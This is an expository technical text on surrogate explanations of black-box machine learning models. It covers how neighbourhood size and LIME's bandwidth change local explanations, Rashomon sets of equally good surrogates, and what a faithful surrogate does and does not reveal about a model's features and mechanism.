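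For a classifier, the inequality is almost uninformative about a single input. A program can always print the correct output, so $C(y \mid x)$ is never much larger than the length of that output, which is one bit for "default" or "no default". Even for a chatbot, the bound on the explanation of one answer is never much larger than the answer's length. Suzuki and Wang note that a global explanation must be at least as long as the longest local one, up to a constant.

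We can get a stronger bound for a global explanation by treating a long list of inputs as one input. Suppose the shortest program that produces the outcomes of a million loans from their applications is 300,000 bits long, and a model's total log loss on those outcomes is 250,000 bits. A completely faithful explanation of the model then needs at least about 50,000 bits. We could not calculate the length of the shortest program, though, because this kind of complexity is uncomputable too.

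A network's weights and code are a completely faithful explanation of it, but hardly a readable one. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a billion 16-bit weights take up 16 billion bits, while a person reading English day and night for a year would read about 4 billion bits. This comparison doesn't rule out a shorter explanation that is also faithful.

Surrogates are usually allowed some error, and Suzuki and Wang leave approximate explanations to future work. But their inequality can also be applied to the surrogate instead of the black box. A surrogate is a completely faithful explanation of itself, so a short one must have a high log loss on a complex task. For example, if the correct outputs have an average complexity of 10,000 bits, a 1,000-bit surrogate has an average log loss of at least about 9,000 bits, ignoring the smaller terms. If the black box's average loss is 2,000 bits, the two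 losses differ by at least about 7,000 bits on average.

Average log loss doesn't measure how often the surrogate and the black box disagree. A surrogate that assigns zero probability to a single rare correct output has infinite average log loss, even if it matches the black box everywhere else.

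## How large should the neighbourhood be?

A smaller region usually makes the black box easier to imitate, but the surrogate then covers fewer inputs. Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that we could shrink the region until even a very simple model fits well, but the result would probably be of little use. If two surrogates have the same fidelity and complexity, they prefer the one with the larger region, because its explanation generalises further.

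### How much simpler a local surrogate can be

The grid surrogate, which returns one constant per cell, shows how complexity depends on the radius. Suppose again that every feature runs from 0 to 1 and that the black box has a slope of at most $S$. If we measure the distance between two inputs by their largest difference in any single feature (the maximum norm), the ball of radius $r$ is a cube with sides of length $2r$. Cells of width $2\delta/S$ keep the worst-case error within $\delta$, so a ball that lies inside the input space needs

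$$\left\lceil \frac{Sr}{\delta} \right\rceil^d \text{ cells.}$$

For five features, $S = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the numbers are as follows.

| Radius | 0.5 (all inputs) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 100,000 | 1,024 | 32 | 1 |
| Share of the input space | 100% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |

The number of cells falls in proportion to the volume of the region, so explaining every input with one-cell surrogates would take 100,000 of them, as many as the global grid has cells. Using a small region therefore requires fewer cells only for someone who asks about a single borrower. Even then, a one-cell surrogate is a constant, so it shows that the output hardly changes nearby but not which features matter.

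Rao claims a much larger saving, based on a theorem in the paper that the complexity of a local explanation grows only like $\log(Sr/\delta)$ for a fixed number of features. Rao takes this as a reason why methods such as LIME can be more tractable than global ones. The argument works for balls of radius at most about $\delta/S$, where a single constant is accurate enough and the surrogate stores only one number.

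The proof fails for larger balls. It divides the ball into about $(Sr/\delta)^d$ pieces and describes a program that finds the piece containing the input and returns that piece's constant. But Rao counts only the bits needed for $r$, $\delta$ and $S$, so the program doesn't store the constants. It also can't compute them from those three numbers, because two black boxes with the same slope limit can have completely different outputs in the ball. If we include the black box in the program to supply the constants, the surrogate is no longer simple.

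The theorem also conflicts with Rao's result for global explanations. A large enough ball contains every input, so the theorem implies that a global explanation needs only logarithmic complexity, but Rao finds elsewhere that the complexity grows exponentially with the number of features. The bumps and dents that made some black boxes hard to imitate globally also fit into a ball, so some black boxes need at least $m^d$ bits there, for any whole number $m$ below $Sr/\delta$. With the settings in the table and a radius of 0.25, the minimum is $4^5$, or 1,024 bits. For the hardest black boxes with five features, doubling the radius therefore multiplies the complexity by roughly 32.

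### How far a straight line reaches

Most local surrogates are linear, and on a smooth black box a linear model can cover a much larger ball than a constant. Suppose the curvature is at most $M$, meaning that the second derivative of the output along any straight line through the ball lies between $-M$ and $M$. We now use Euclidean distance. The obvious surrogate is the tangent at the query,

$$T(x) = f(x^*) + \nabla f(x^*)\cdot(x - x^*),$$

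where $\nabla f(x^*)$ is the list of partial derivatives at $x^*$. Taylor's theorem limits its error to $M\|x - x^*\|^2/2$, which is at most $Mr^2/2$ in the ball. The error therefore stays within $\delta$ as long as

$$r \le \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{M}}.$$

We can call this the safe radius. For $x^2$, the second derivative is 2, so a tolerance of 0.01 gives a safe radius of 0.1. The best line for $x^2$ reached a radius of 0.14 at this tolerance because it is shifted away from the tangent, splitting the error between the middle and the ends.

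With two or more features, shifting the surrogate may not help. For example, within radius $r$ of zero, the saddle $M(x_1^2 - x_2^2)/2$ rises to $Mr^2/2$ in one direction and falls to $-Mr^2/2$ in another, while its tangent at zero is zero everywhere. Shifting the surrogate up or down from the tangent increases the error in one of these directions, and tilting it doesn't help because the saddle is symmetric. So no larger radius is safe for every black box with curvature $M$.

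A constant has a safe radius of only $\delta/S$. If $S = 1$, $M = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the constant's safe radius is 0.01 and the tangent's is 0.1. With five features, the tangent's ball has 100,000 times the volume of the constant's. Dividing $\delta$ by four also divides the constant's radius by four, but only halves the tangent's.

Somebody who can only query the black box doesn't know $M$, though. Queries can reveal a sharp bend, but they cannot rule one out between the points tried. The formula is no help for a random forest, because the output jumps at every split and no finite $M$ exists. Many neural networks are an intermediate case. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) note in *Regional Explanations* that a network with a piecewise linear activation function is exactly linear within each of many regions. A linear surrogate can match the network perfectly inside one of these regions, but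 the nearest edge may be very close to the query.

### When a smaller region is harder

Shrinking the neighbourhood never increases a surrogate's worst-case error within it. Rao proves that shrinking it also never increases the lowest worst-case error that surrogates of a given complexity can reach.

A surrogate's average error can rise as the neighbourhood shrinks. Suppose a bank's model refuses 5% of applicants and the surrogate is a constant that approves everyone, so it errs on 5% of all applicants. Now consider a ball around an applicant on the boundary between approval and refusal, small enough that the boundary is nearly flat inside it. If applicants are evenly spread there, the model refuses half of them, and the surrogate errs on that half. A constant that refuses everyone does no better, so the lowest error any constant can reach has risen from 5% to 50%. Shrinking the ball further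 doesn't reduce this error. A tree with a single split might, but it adds a question to the explanation.

Smaller regions are still easier to fit on average. If we divide the inputs into parts and fit a new surrogate of the same type in each, the weighted average of their lowest errors cannot exceed the lowest global error. In the example, 10% of applicants might be in parts where the model refuses half, and the other 90% in parts where it refuses nobody, so it again refuses 5% overall. But the difficult parts may contain the people who most want an explanation, since an applicant who was narrowly refused has good reason to ask what would have changed the outcome.

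### The explanation changes with the radius

The radius affects the content of an explanation as well as its error. Take the black box $f(x) = x^3 - 0.3x$ for inputs between −2 and 2, with the query at 0. If we spread samples evenly from $-r$ to $r$, the least-squares line has a slope of

$$\tfrac{3}{5}r^2 - 0.3.$$

| Radius | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the best line | −0.28 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
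| $R^2$ | 0.999 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.21 |

Near the query, the output falls as the input rises, but over the whole range it mostly rises. Each slope is correct for its own region, and more samples would not remove the difference. As the neighbourhood widens, $R^2$ drops to zero and then recovers, although the error in the original units keeps growing.

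Poyiadzi and colleagues found that a surrogate's coefficient can change sign with the size of the neighbourhood. They trained a neural network on the half-moons data, a toy dataset with two features and two classes that form interlocking crescents. They then drew four circles of different sizes around one input, sampled 2,000 points evenly from each, and fitted a logistic regression (a linear model that outputs a probability) to the network's labels. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle and negative in the other three. Fidelity improved as the circle shrank, but the two smallest circles gave nearly the same fidelity and coefficients.

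They then checked how much of this could be sampling noise by fitting 500 surrogates at every radius, each to a different draw of 200 points. As the radius grew, average accuracy fell, the surrogates differed slightly more from one another, and one average coefficient again went from negative to positive. Repeating the fit helps to distinguish two reasons for doubting a sign. If the 500 surrogates agree on the sign at each radius but the sign changes between radii, the explanation really depends on the region. If they disagree at a single radius, the sample is too small to determine the sign of a coefficient so close to zero.

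Other sweeps show how neighbourhood size affects complexity. On a toy problem with circular classes, decision trees without a size limit kept good fidelity and became simpler as the region shrank. On a diabetes dataset, Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted logistic regressions with a lasso penalty that they gradually relaxed. Smaller radii generally gave higher accuracy as the penalty was relaxed, and the first models on the path needed fewer features. These results come from a handful of inputs, so they show that a coefficient can change sign but not how often.

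### What the bandwidth does to LIME

LIME uses a bandwidth instead of a radius, and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list it among the settings that are hard to tune. *Meaningful Insights*, Visani's (2023) doctoral thesis on explaining credit models, gives LIME's default for tabular data as $0.75\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. By default, every query therefore gets the same bandwidth, however sharply the black box's output curves near it.

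The default neighbourhood is also so wide that the explanation is hardly local. LIME's standard version for tables gives a sample the weight $e^{-k/(2\nu^2)}$, where $k$ is the number of features on which the sample falls into a different bin from the query and $\nu$ is the bandwidth. With the default bandwidth, a sample that differs on every feature still has a weight of about 0.41.

A very small bandwidth can reduce every feature's weight to zero. This happened at a bandwidth of 0.1 when Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, used LIME to explain a random forest trained on wine data, with the boxes switched off. Raising the bandwidth from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features in the explanation.

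The zeros arise because LIME generates its samples without regard to the bandwidth and weights them afterwards. At a bandwidth of 0.1, a sample at distance 1 has a weight of $e^{-100}$, or less than $10^{-43}$. Nearly all the weight then falls on the query, a single point, which a constant fits perfectly. Some studies use bandwidths this small; *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) fixes the bandwidth at 0.1 and draws 200 samples per query. Whether that bandwidth is too small depends on how far the samples lie from the query.

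Gaudel and colleagues propose S-LIME as a remedy, which draws samples at about the scale of the bandwidth and weights them equally. For tabular data, it adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to the bandwidth. For images, it partly fades patches to black instead of removing them. As the bandwidth shrinks, the surrogate's coefficients approach the black box's partial derivatives, provided these exist.

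Gaudel and colleagues tested S-LIME on some black boxes whose important features they knew. On one of these, a logistic regression trained on COMPAS (a dataset about criminal defendants and reoffending), S-LIME's explanations included all the important features, while LIME's included 52% of them on average. For a neural network on the same data, $R^2$ was 0.79 with S-LIME and 0.31 with LIME. For a random forest, it was 0.30 with both. A forest's output is flat between jumps, so if the bandwidth is small enough, all of S-LIME's samples get the same output and its weights are zero too. Gaudel and colleagues suggest a larger bandwidth or a rule-based surrogate for such models. S-LIME also doesn't work for text, because it needs inputs that can change gradually.

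### Weights that vanish or change sign

The bandwidth can also give a feature that matters a weight of zero, as it did in the simplified version of LIME that Garreau and von Luxburg analysed. In that version, a feature's weight for a linear black box depends on the difference between the feature's weighted averages inside and outside the query's box. The weighted samples form a bell curve whose centre is near the query when the bandwidth is small and moves towards the mean of the data as the bandwidth grows. If a bandwidth puts the centre at the midpoint of the box, the two averages are equal and the weight is zero, whatever the black box's derivative with respect to that feature.

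Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the query has a value of 0.5. Its box, the quarter of the data just above the median, runs from 0 to 0.67. The centre of the bell curve is at

$$\frac{0.5}{1 + \nu^2},$$

which reaches the midpoint of the box when $\nu$ is about 0.69. At that bandwidth the feature drops out of the explanation. Below it, a feature that raises the output gets a negative weight, and above it a positive one, although the black box is the same straight line everywhere.

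In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) found that the bandwidth in standard LIME has no effect on the weights for a linear black box. For each feature, LIME reduces the influence of all samples outside the query's box by the same factor, so the averages inside and outside the box stay the same. The number of boxes per feature can still cancel the weights. In one experiment with evenly spread training data and a query near the middle, increasing it from four to five brought all the weights close to zero.

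For non-linear black boxes the bandwidth matters in the standard version too. All weights go to zero as it shrinks, and on the way some can change sign, as one did for a model trained on wine data. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore recommend a large bandwidth and consider the default satisfactory. This prevents the weights from vanishing, but at the expense of locality. With four boxes, as the bandwidth grows, each weight approaches

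$$\tfrac{4}{3}\,\big(\text{average output in the query's box on that feature} - \text{average output overall}\big),$$

and both averages are taken over samples from the whole range of the other features.

Amoukou and Brunel tested the effect of bandwidth on real German credit data, with 1,000 applicants and 20 features. They trained a random forest on 80% of the data and used LIME to explain its predictions for the rest. They first set the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of inputs, a common rule of thumb, and then halved it. About 20% of LIME's coefficients changed sign. Some of these changes may be sampling noise in coefficients close to zero, since LIME can give different results even with identical settings. But an applicant who reads that a feature counted in favour of a loan cannot tell whether it would count against one at half the bandwidth.

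### Setting the region by purpose or by stability

Sometimes the purpose of the explanation determines the region. If an applicant could raise their credit score by at most 30 points within a year and pay off two months of arrears, the region should cover those changes and needn't go much further. Its width can differ for each feature. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest something similar, an ellipsoid whose radii follow from the user's needs.

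Without such a purpose, one option is to look for explanations that stay the same when the method is run again. Visani's OptiLIME asks the user for a target $R^2$, such as 0.9, and looks for the largest bandwidth that meets it. The idea is that a small bandwidth gives a closer fit and a large one gives more stable coefficients. The search maximises

$$\begin{cases} R^2(\nu) & \text{if } R^2(\nu) \le R^2_{\text{target}},\\ 2R^2_{\text{target}} - R^2(\nu) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

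which peaks where $R^2$ equals the target. Explaining the predicted risk of death for two people in a medical dataset took 123 and 147 seconds on a laptop.

OptiLIME relies on $R^2$ falling steadily as the bandwidth grows. Visani observed this on a toy dataset, but Gaudel and colleagues found that it fails at some bandwidths on the wine data. The assumption also fails for $x^3 - 0.3x$. With evenly spread samples, $R^2$ equals 0.8 at a radius of 0.52, where the fitted slope is −0.14, and again at 1.98, where it is 2.1. A rule that selects the largest region would choose the second radius and report the wrong direction for inputs near the query.

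A small region does not in itself make a surrogate unstable, either. Visani argues that coefficients vary more when the inputs are less spread out, which is true if the surrogate's errors stay the same size. But on a smooth black box, the errors shrink faster than the spread as the region gets smaller. For $x^3 - 0.3x$ and $n$ samples drawn uniformly from the interval, the slope has a standard error of about $0.32\,r^2/\sqrt{n}$, so it is more stable at a smaller radius. Similarly, Poyiadzi and colleagues' 500 surrogates differed slightly less at small radii. Poyiadzi and colleagues drew all their samples inside the circle, while LIME draws them everywhere and, at a small bandwidth, effectively discards most of them.

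It is therefore worth trying more samples, or samples closer to the query, before widening the region. *Green LIME* (2025) lists methods that increase the sample size until the explanation settles and others that tune the bandwidth, but notes that approaches based on repeated runs need a lot of computation. Knab and colleagues also describe a variant that adapts the weights automatically while fitting the surrogate.

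Some algorithms need many more samples when the neighbourhood is small. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) presents two ways to fit a surrogate that matches the black box at the query. The slower one is an exact search, and clustering the samples more tightly improves its guarantee without requiring more samples. For the faster one, the number of samples the theory requires grows with $\cosh^4(c/2)$, where $c$ measures how tightly the samples cluster, so it rises about 19-fold from $c = 1$ to $c = 3$. As $c$ grows, the theory also gives a weaker guarantee of how close the faster algorithm comes to the best surrogate.

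### Testing how far an explanation holds

We can also fix the explanation and the tolerance, then work out the radius. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) use only queries to look for the largest cube around an input on which a given explanation keeps its fidelity above a chosen level with high probability. We can reuse the explanation for other inputs inside the cube instead of computing a new one. We can also compare explanation methods by the size of their cubes.

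A basic version of such a test goes through a list of radii from smallest to largest. For each radius, we draw 299 new inputs from the ball and check whether the surrogate is within $\delta$ of the black box on all of them. We stop at the first radius that fails and keep the one before it. If more than 1% of the inputs in a ball break the tolerance, the chance that 299 draws miss them all is below 5%. We can only end up with such a ball if the smallest such ball on the list passes the test, so the chance of that is also below 5%, however many radii we try.

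Unlike a stability criterion, this criterion gives the reader both the surrogate's error and the region it covers. If the explanation holds only in a tiny ball, a slightly more complex surrogate may be better. A single radius doesn't show how the coefficients change outside the ball, so it makes sense to include a sweep over radii as well if any coefficient is close to changing sign.

### Regions that follow the black box

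A ball around the query may include regions where the black box behaves quite differently. Amoukou and Brunel's R-LOCO instead groups inputs for which the same features matter. For each input in a dataset, it estimates how much the prediction gets worse without each feature. It then clusters inputs with similar results and explains an input by the averages in its cluster.

One of the models used to test R-LOCO has six features. It adds the first two if the sixth is at most zero, and the third and fourth otherwise. R-LOCO identified the features in use with 97% accuracy, against 53% for LIME. On a harder model that multiplies features, the figures were 67% and 44%. Given the correct regions, R-LOCO reached 100% on the first model and 94% on the second, so most of its errors came from the clustering. The tests suit R-LOCO because these models consist of regions with separate formulas.

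The clustering can miss a difference in direction. Suppose a black box returns the second feature if the first is positive, and minus the second feature if the first is negative. Leaving out either feature increases the squared error by the same amount in both cases, so R-LOCO cannot separate the two cases, although the second feature has opposite effects in them. Amoukou and Brunel suggest also clustering on the signed change in the output. R-LOCO returns feature importances rather than a surrogate, but they point out that one could fit a linear model within each region.

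GLEAMS, another method from Visani's thesis, does produce a surrogate. It queries the black box at points spread over the whole input space, then keeps splitting the space into boxes until a linear model fits well enough in each. A borrower's explanation is the linear model for their box, and the edges of the box show exactly whom it covers. But the number of query points doubles with each additional feature, so 20 features require at least a million points. Two nearly identical borrowers on opposite sides of an edge can also get different explanations. This would be less likely if each explanation were fitted within a ball centred on the borrower.

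## Can different surrogates pass the same test?

Several surrogates can pass the same test, even when the black box, region, error measure and limits are fixed. Every candidate whose error is within the tolerance passes, and the definition has no criterion for choosing among those that pass. These candidates form the *near-optimal set*. They may rely on different features and so give readers conflicting accounts of the black box.

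### The wrong feature can pass

Suppose a black box predicts default exactly when a borrower is behind on payments. It also receives, but ignores, whether the bank has charged the borrower a late fee. Half of all borrowers are behind, and the two features agree for 97% of borrowers. The other 3% either are behind but had the fee waived, or paid a fee and have since caught up.

One surrogate tree splits only on whether the borrower is behind on payments, and it always matches the black box. Another splits only on the fee and disagrees with the black box for 3% of borrowers. Both pass a test with a 5% tolerance, whether the tolerance is measured from zero or from the lowest possible error, which is zero here. A borrower who read the fee tree might persuade the bank to waive the fee, but the black box's prediction would stay the same.

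Linear surrogates have even more freedom. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the borrower is behind and $x_2$ be 1 if there was a fee, with 0 otherwise, and consider

$$T = (1-w)\,x_1 + w\,x_2.$$

This surrogate is exact when the features agree and off by $|w|$ when they don't, so its mean squared error is $0.03w^2$. If the tolerance for this error is 0.05, every $w$ between −1.29 and 1.29 passes. The weight on being behind then ranges from −0.29 to 2.29, so some passing surrogates give a negative weight to the only feature the black box uses.

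The tolerance limits the surrogates' outputs more tightly than their weights. Wherever two yes/no surrogates give different answers, one of them must disagree with the black box. If each disagrees with the black box on at most 5% of inputs, they can differ from each other on at most 10%.

Different surrogates can still pass the same test when the region is smaller. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that if some explanation in the class is exact, removing queries can add exact explanations but never remove any. If we leave out the 3% of exceptions, the fee tree becomes exact too, so no tolerance can exclude it. Local surrogates have the same problem in any neighbourhood where the two features always agree.

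### Rashomon sets

The statistician Leo Breiman described the effect for ordinary prediction models in 2001 and named it after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), Fisher, Rudin and Dominici defined the Rashomon set as every model in a class whose expected error is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of a reference model. Bressan and colleagues use the same name for the set of surrogate trees whose error is within their absolute tolerance.

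Fisher and colleagues applied the idea to COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its workings are secret, so they fitted models to the scores, which makes those models surrogates. They measured how much a model relies on a group of features by the ratio

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{\text{error after scrambling those features}}{\text{ordinary error}}.$$

A reliance value of 1 means that scrambling makes no difference. The range of reliance across the near-optimal set was calculated using data on 3,373 defendants and a tolerance of about 10% of the reference model's error.

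| Features | Reference model | Near-optimal set |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
| Age, number of prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

A good surrogate for COMPAS can ignore race and sex, or rely on them so much that scrambling them raises its error by up to 56%. All good surrogates in the class rely heavily on the second group of variables. To draw conclusions about COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues have to assume that at least one of the good surrogates relies on each group as much as COMPAS does.

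Near-optimal sets can be large. In *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), a study of street-scene classifiers, all 100 boosted-tree models trained with different random choices fell within a 5% tolerance, as did 32 of 116 graph neural networks. These models learned from true labels, so the figures are only a rough guide to surrogates. Counting trees can also exaggerate the variety, because a tree that splits on credit score and then arrears may give the same answers as one that splits in the opposite order. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) therefore counts the distinct functions in a near-optimal set as well as the trees.

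*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) defines a similar set for explanations. Each explanation in the set must be close to the true one and help a model predict well. The first condition could exclude the fee tree, but only someone who already knew the true explanation could apply it.

### Refitting on a new sample

A single method with fixed settings can also produce different surrogates, because it fits each one to a random sample. This is more likely when several candidates are nearly equally good, since chance may decide between them. In the fee example, a sample of 30 borrowers has a 40% chance of containing no exceptions ($0.97^{30}$). Both trees then fit the sample perfectly, and the learner's choice between them is arbitrary. With 300 borrowers, the chance of a sample with no exceptions is about one in 9,000.

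In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) measured this instability in surrogates for random forests. They kept each forest fixed and fitted 100 trees to it, generating new inputs for each tree. The trees had up to five levels of questions. One procedure drew a single sample nine times as large as the training data. The other tested at each split whether a fresh sample would probably lead to the same choice. If not, it generated more inputs, up to 500,000. The table gives results for four of their eight datasets.

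| Data | Different trees, single sample | Different trees, adaptive sample | Runs that gave the most common adaptive tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| Cars | 70 | 41 | 13 |

With the single sample, all 100 trees differed from one another on five of the eight datasets. Both procedures agreed with the forest on roughly 80% of inputs or more, and neither had significantly better fidelity, so comparing their fidelity would not have revealed the instability. But Zhou and colleagues count two trees as different if any threshold differs, so some of these trees may be nearly equivalent.

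The adaptive procedure needs so many inputs because some splits are almost equally good. Halving the best split's advantage over its rival quadruples the number of inputs needed to detect it with the same confidence. The risk of getting a different split also accumulates over the tree. If each of 31 splits has a 95% chance of coming out the same again, the whole tree repeats only about 20% of the time. By comparison, Trepan required 1,000 examples at a node.

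LIME has the same weakness. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) ran it 100 times on each of several inputs and recorded the top three features each time. On artificial data with eight features, the top three changed between runs, but for one newsgroup post they were always "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom".

Stable explanations can still be inaccurate. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured how similar the weights were between runs, on a scale where 1 means their proportions never changed. Linear surrogates scored at least 0.980 on all eight datasets, although they fitted the black box poorly on most of them. On handwritten digits, the neural tree was more faithful than the linear model but scored only 0.816. The score can also be high when a weight changes sign. If one run gives two features weights of 10 and 0.5 and another gives 10 and −0.5, the similarity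 is 0.995.

Repeated runs also don't show which features other good surrogates use. Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS and ran LIME on it 50 times for each of two defendants. LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race and age, and the researchers concluded that COMPAS probably uses demographic features. That doesn't follow for race, because LIME's consistency is evidence about this one forest, and the range found by Fisher and colleagues includes good imitations of COMPAS that ignore race. They also note that COMPAS does not use race explicitly, though it may use features that correlate with it.

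### Disagreement between methods

Explanations can also differ because they come from different methods. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared LIME and KernelSHAP with four methods that use the black box's gradients. To limit sampling noise, the researchers usually increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much. On COMPAS data, which has seven features, KernelSHAP could use all 128 subsets of features and so had no sampling error.

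The methods still disagreed. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same positions. This measure is strict, because moving one word from last place to first shifts all the others and gives a score of zero. But even when order was ignored, two of the more similar gradient methods shared only 61% of their top words.

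LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top image patches on photographs, so explanation methods don't always conflict. When two methods do conflict, neither is necessarily wrong, because LIME and KernelSHAP weight their samples differently and the gradient methods don't fit surrogates.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered explanations that disagreed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. In a separate survey, 14 people said they encountered disagreements at work. Seven of them followed personal rules, such as using a favourite method, and five had no way of resolving the conflict. Only two suggested using a measure such as fidelity.

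### What each remedy removes

Larger samples reduce the variation from random sampling, and enough inputs nearly eliminate it unless two candidates are exactly tied. But larger samples don't shrink the near-optimal set to a single model. The fee tree's true error is 3%, within the tolerance, however many borrowers we sample. The experiments by Krishna and colleagues show that larger samples don't make different methods agree either.

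Choosing the simplest surrogate settles which of several good models to use only if one is simpler than the rest. Several trees in the near-optimal set can share the smallest depth. In the fee example, both trees have one split. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a case in which two minimal explanations mirror each other, so simplicity is no reason to prefer either.

The simplest surrogate that passes the test may be misleading. Suppose a black box combines three features and ignores a fourth, but the fourth matches its output 97% of the time. The simplest tree to pass would contain a single question, about the fourth feature. Choosing the most faithful tree instead would avoid this if the reader could follow three questions, but not if the tree were limited to one.

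Reporting only what all good surrogates share makes the result independent of which one the learner picks. This is informative for COMPAS, where every good surrogate relies on age, prior offences and the felony charge. In the fee example, the two trees have no feature in common, so there would be nothing to report. This approach also doesn't remove sampling variation. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) found that importance measures calculated over a whole set of near-optimal models were unstable when the data changed slightly.

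A related approach is to keep only the surrogates whose explanations agree. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) does this for computer simulations, arguing that if several different kinds of surrogate agree on both predictions and explanations, the agreement is unlikely to be an artefact of one algorithm. This is a reasonable check on the algorithms, but surrogates fitted to the same inputs can share a mistake. For example, if the black box combined three features, surrogates limited to one question might all wrongly choose the fourth feature.

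The last option is to disclose the whole set of good surrogates, which removes none of the three sources of variation but shows readers how much the surrogates differ. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this whenever the evidence doesn't single out one explanation. The main obstacle has been computing the set. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) calls finding every member infeasible and works with a subset. For small decision trees, *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) reports an algorithm that regularly recovers almost the entire set with orders of magnitude less time and memory than earlier methods. Like the optimal-tree solvers, it should work for surrogates too.

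Readers would still struggle with hundreds of trees, even though each was meant to be simple enough to read on its own. A range like the one for COMPAS, or a few trees chosen because they rely on different features, would be easier to use. The disclosed set also covers only one candidate class and one error measure, so it doesn't settle disagreements between methods. To avoid those disagreements, users have to choose the region, candidate class and error measure before they see any explanations.

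Anyone who can query the black box can also test the surrogates on inputs where they disagree. In the fee example, those are borrowers with arrears but no fee, or a fee but no arrears. If the bank has too few of these cases, it can create artificial ones. When they make up half of the test inputs, the fee tree's error rises from 3% to 50%, while the other tree's error stays at zero.

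## What does a faithful surrogate tell us about the black box?

Suppose those extra tests have ruled out the fee tree, and the tree that splits on arrears agrees with the black box on every borrower we try. Under the definition of a surrogate explanation, we can conclude only that the tree predicts the black box's outputs on the region where we measured the error. We can't conclude that the black box uses arrears too, or that it works by applying the same split as the tree.

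### Outputs, features and mechanism

Fossemò and colleagues limit an explanation's error and complexity, but they set no conditions on features or inner workings. The error $L(T, f, A)$ depends on the black box only through its outputs on $A$, so if two black boxes give the same outputs there, every surrogate has the same error on both, however differently they work inside.

For example, one bank's model might check only whether a borrower is behind on payments. Another bank's model might store the records of 10,000 past borrowers, find the most similar ones and copy their outcome. If the two models always give the same answers, the one-question tree is a perfect surrogate for both. But only the second model could leak borrowers' records, and nobody could learn about that risk from the tree.

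Claims about features are easier to test than claims about mechanism. In the sense that matters to an applicant, a model uses a feature if changing that feature alone can change the output. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, prove that this property is testable, meaning that it is the same for any two models that give the same output for every input. A surrogate that matched the black box on every possible input would therefore use the same features as the black box, though it might work differently.

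A surrogate with a small worst-case error can also tell us something about features. Let $x$ and $z$ be two inputs in the region that differ in only one feature. If the surrogate is within $\delta$ of the black box on both, then

$$|f(x) - f(z)| \;\ge\; |T(x) - T(z)| - 2\delta.$$

If a surrogate is within $\delta$ of the black box at two inputs and its output changes by more than $2\delta$ between them, the black box's output must change too. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the line $x - 0.245$ is within 0.005 of $x^2$ and rises by 0.2, so $x^2$ must rise by at least 0.19. A small average error does not guarantee this. The fee tree has a small average error, but the few borrowers it gets wrong are the ones who would show that the fee makes no difference.

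Testing the feature directly is often simpler. We can query the black box on pairs of inputs that differ only in the fee and see whether the output changes. One change proves that the black box uses the fee. If at least 1% of such pairs would show a change, 299 random pairs have at least a 95% chance of including one that does.

The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a secret score that predicts reoffending, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin (2018) objects in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this does not follow. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a score that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

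The similar terms "fidelity" and "faithfulness" add to the confusion. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (2025) uses a definition of faithfulness that requires an explanation to represent the causal process by which the model reached its decision. A surrogate can have 100% fidelity without being faithful in this sense.

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* avoids claims about mechanism by borrowing from constructive empiricism, the philosophical view that a scientific theory only has to be right about what we can observe. Here, we can observe the black box's inputs and outputs. The framework also requires documenting how the surrogate processes an input, step by step, and under what conditions it does not cover an input.

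### Rudin's case for simple models

Rudin thinks that high-stakes decisions should not depend on black boxes with separate explanations, partly because such explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model completely, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original.

This is similar to the complexity gap theorem and, like that theorem, may imply nothing about a smaller region. A linear surrogate can match many neural networks exactly near a given input without being a replacement for them.

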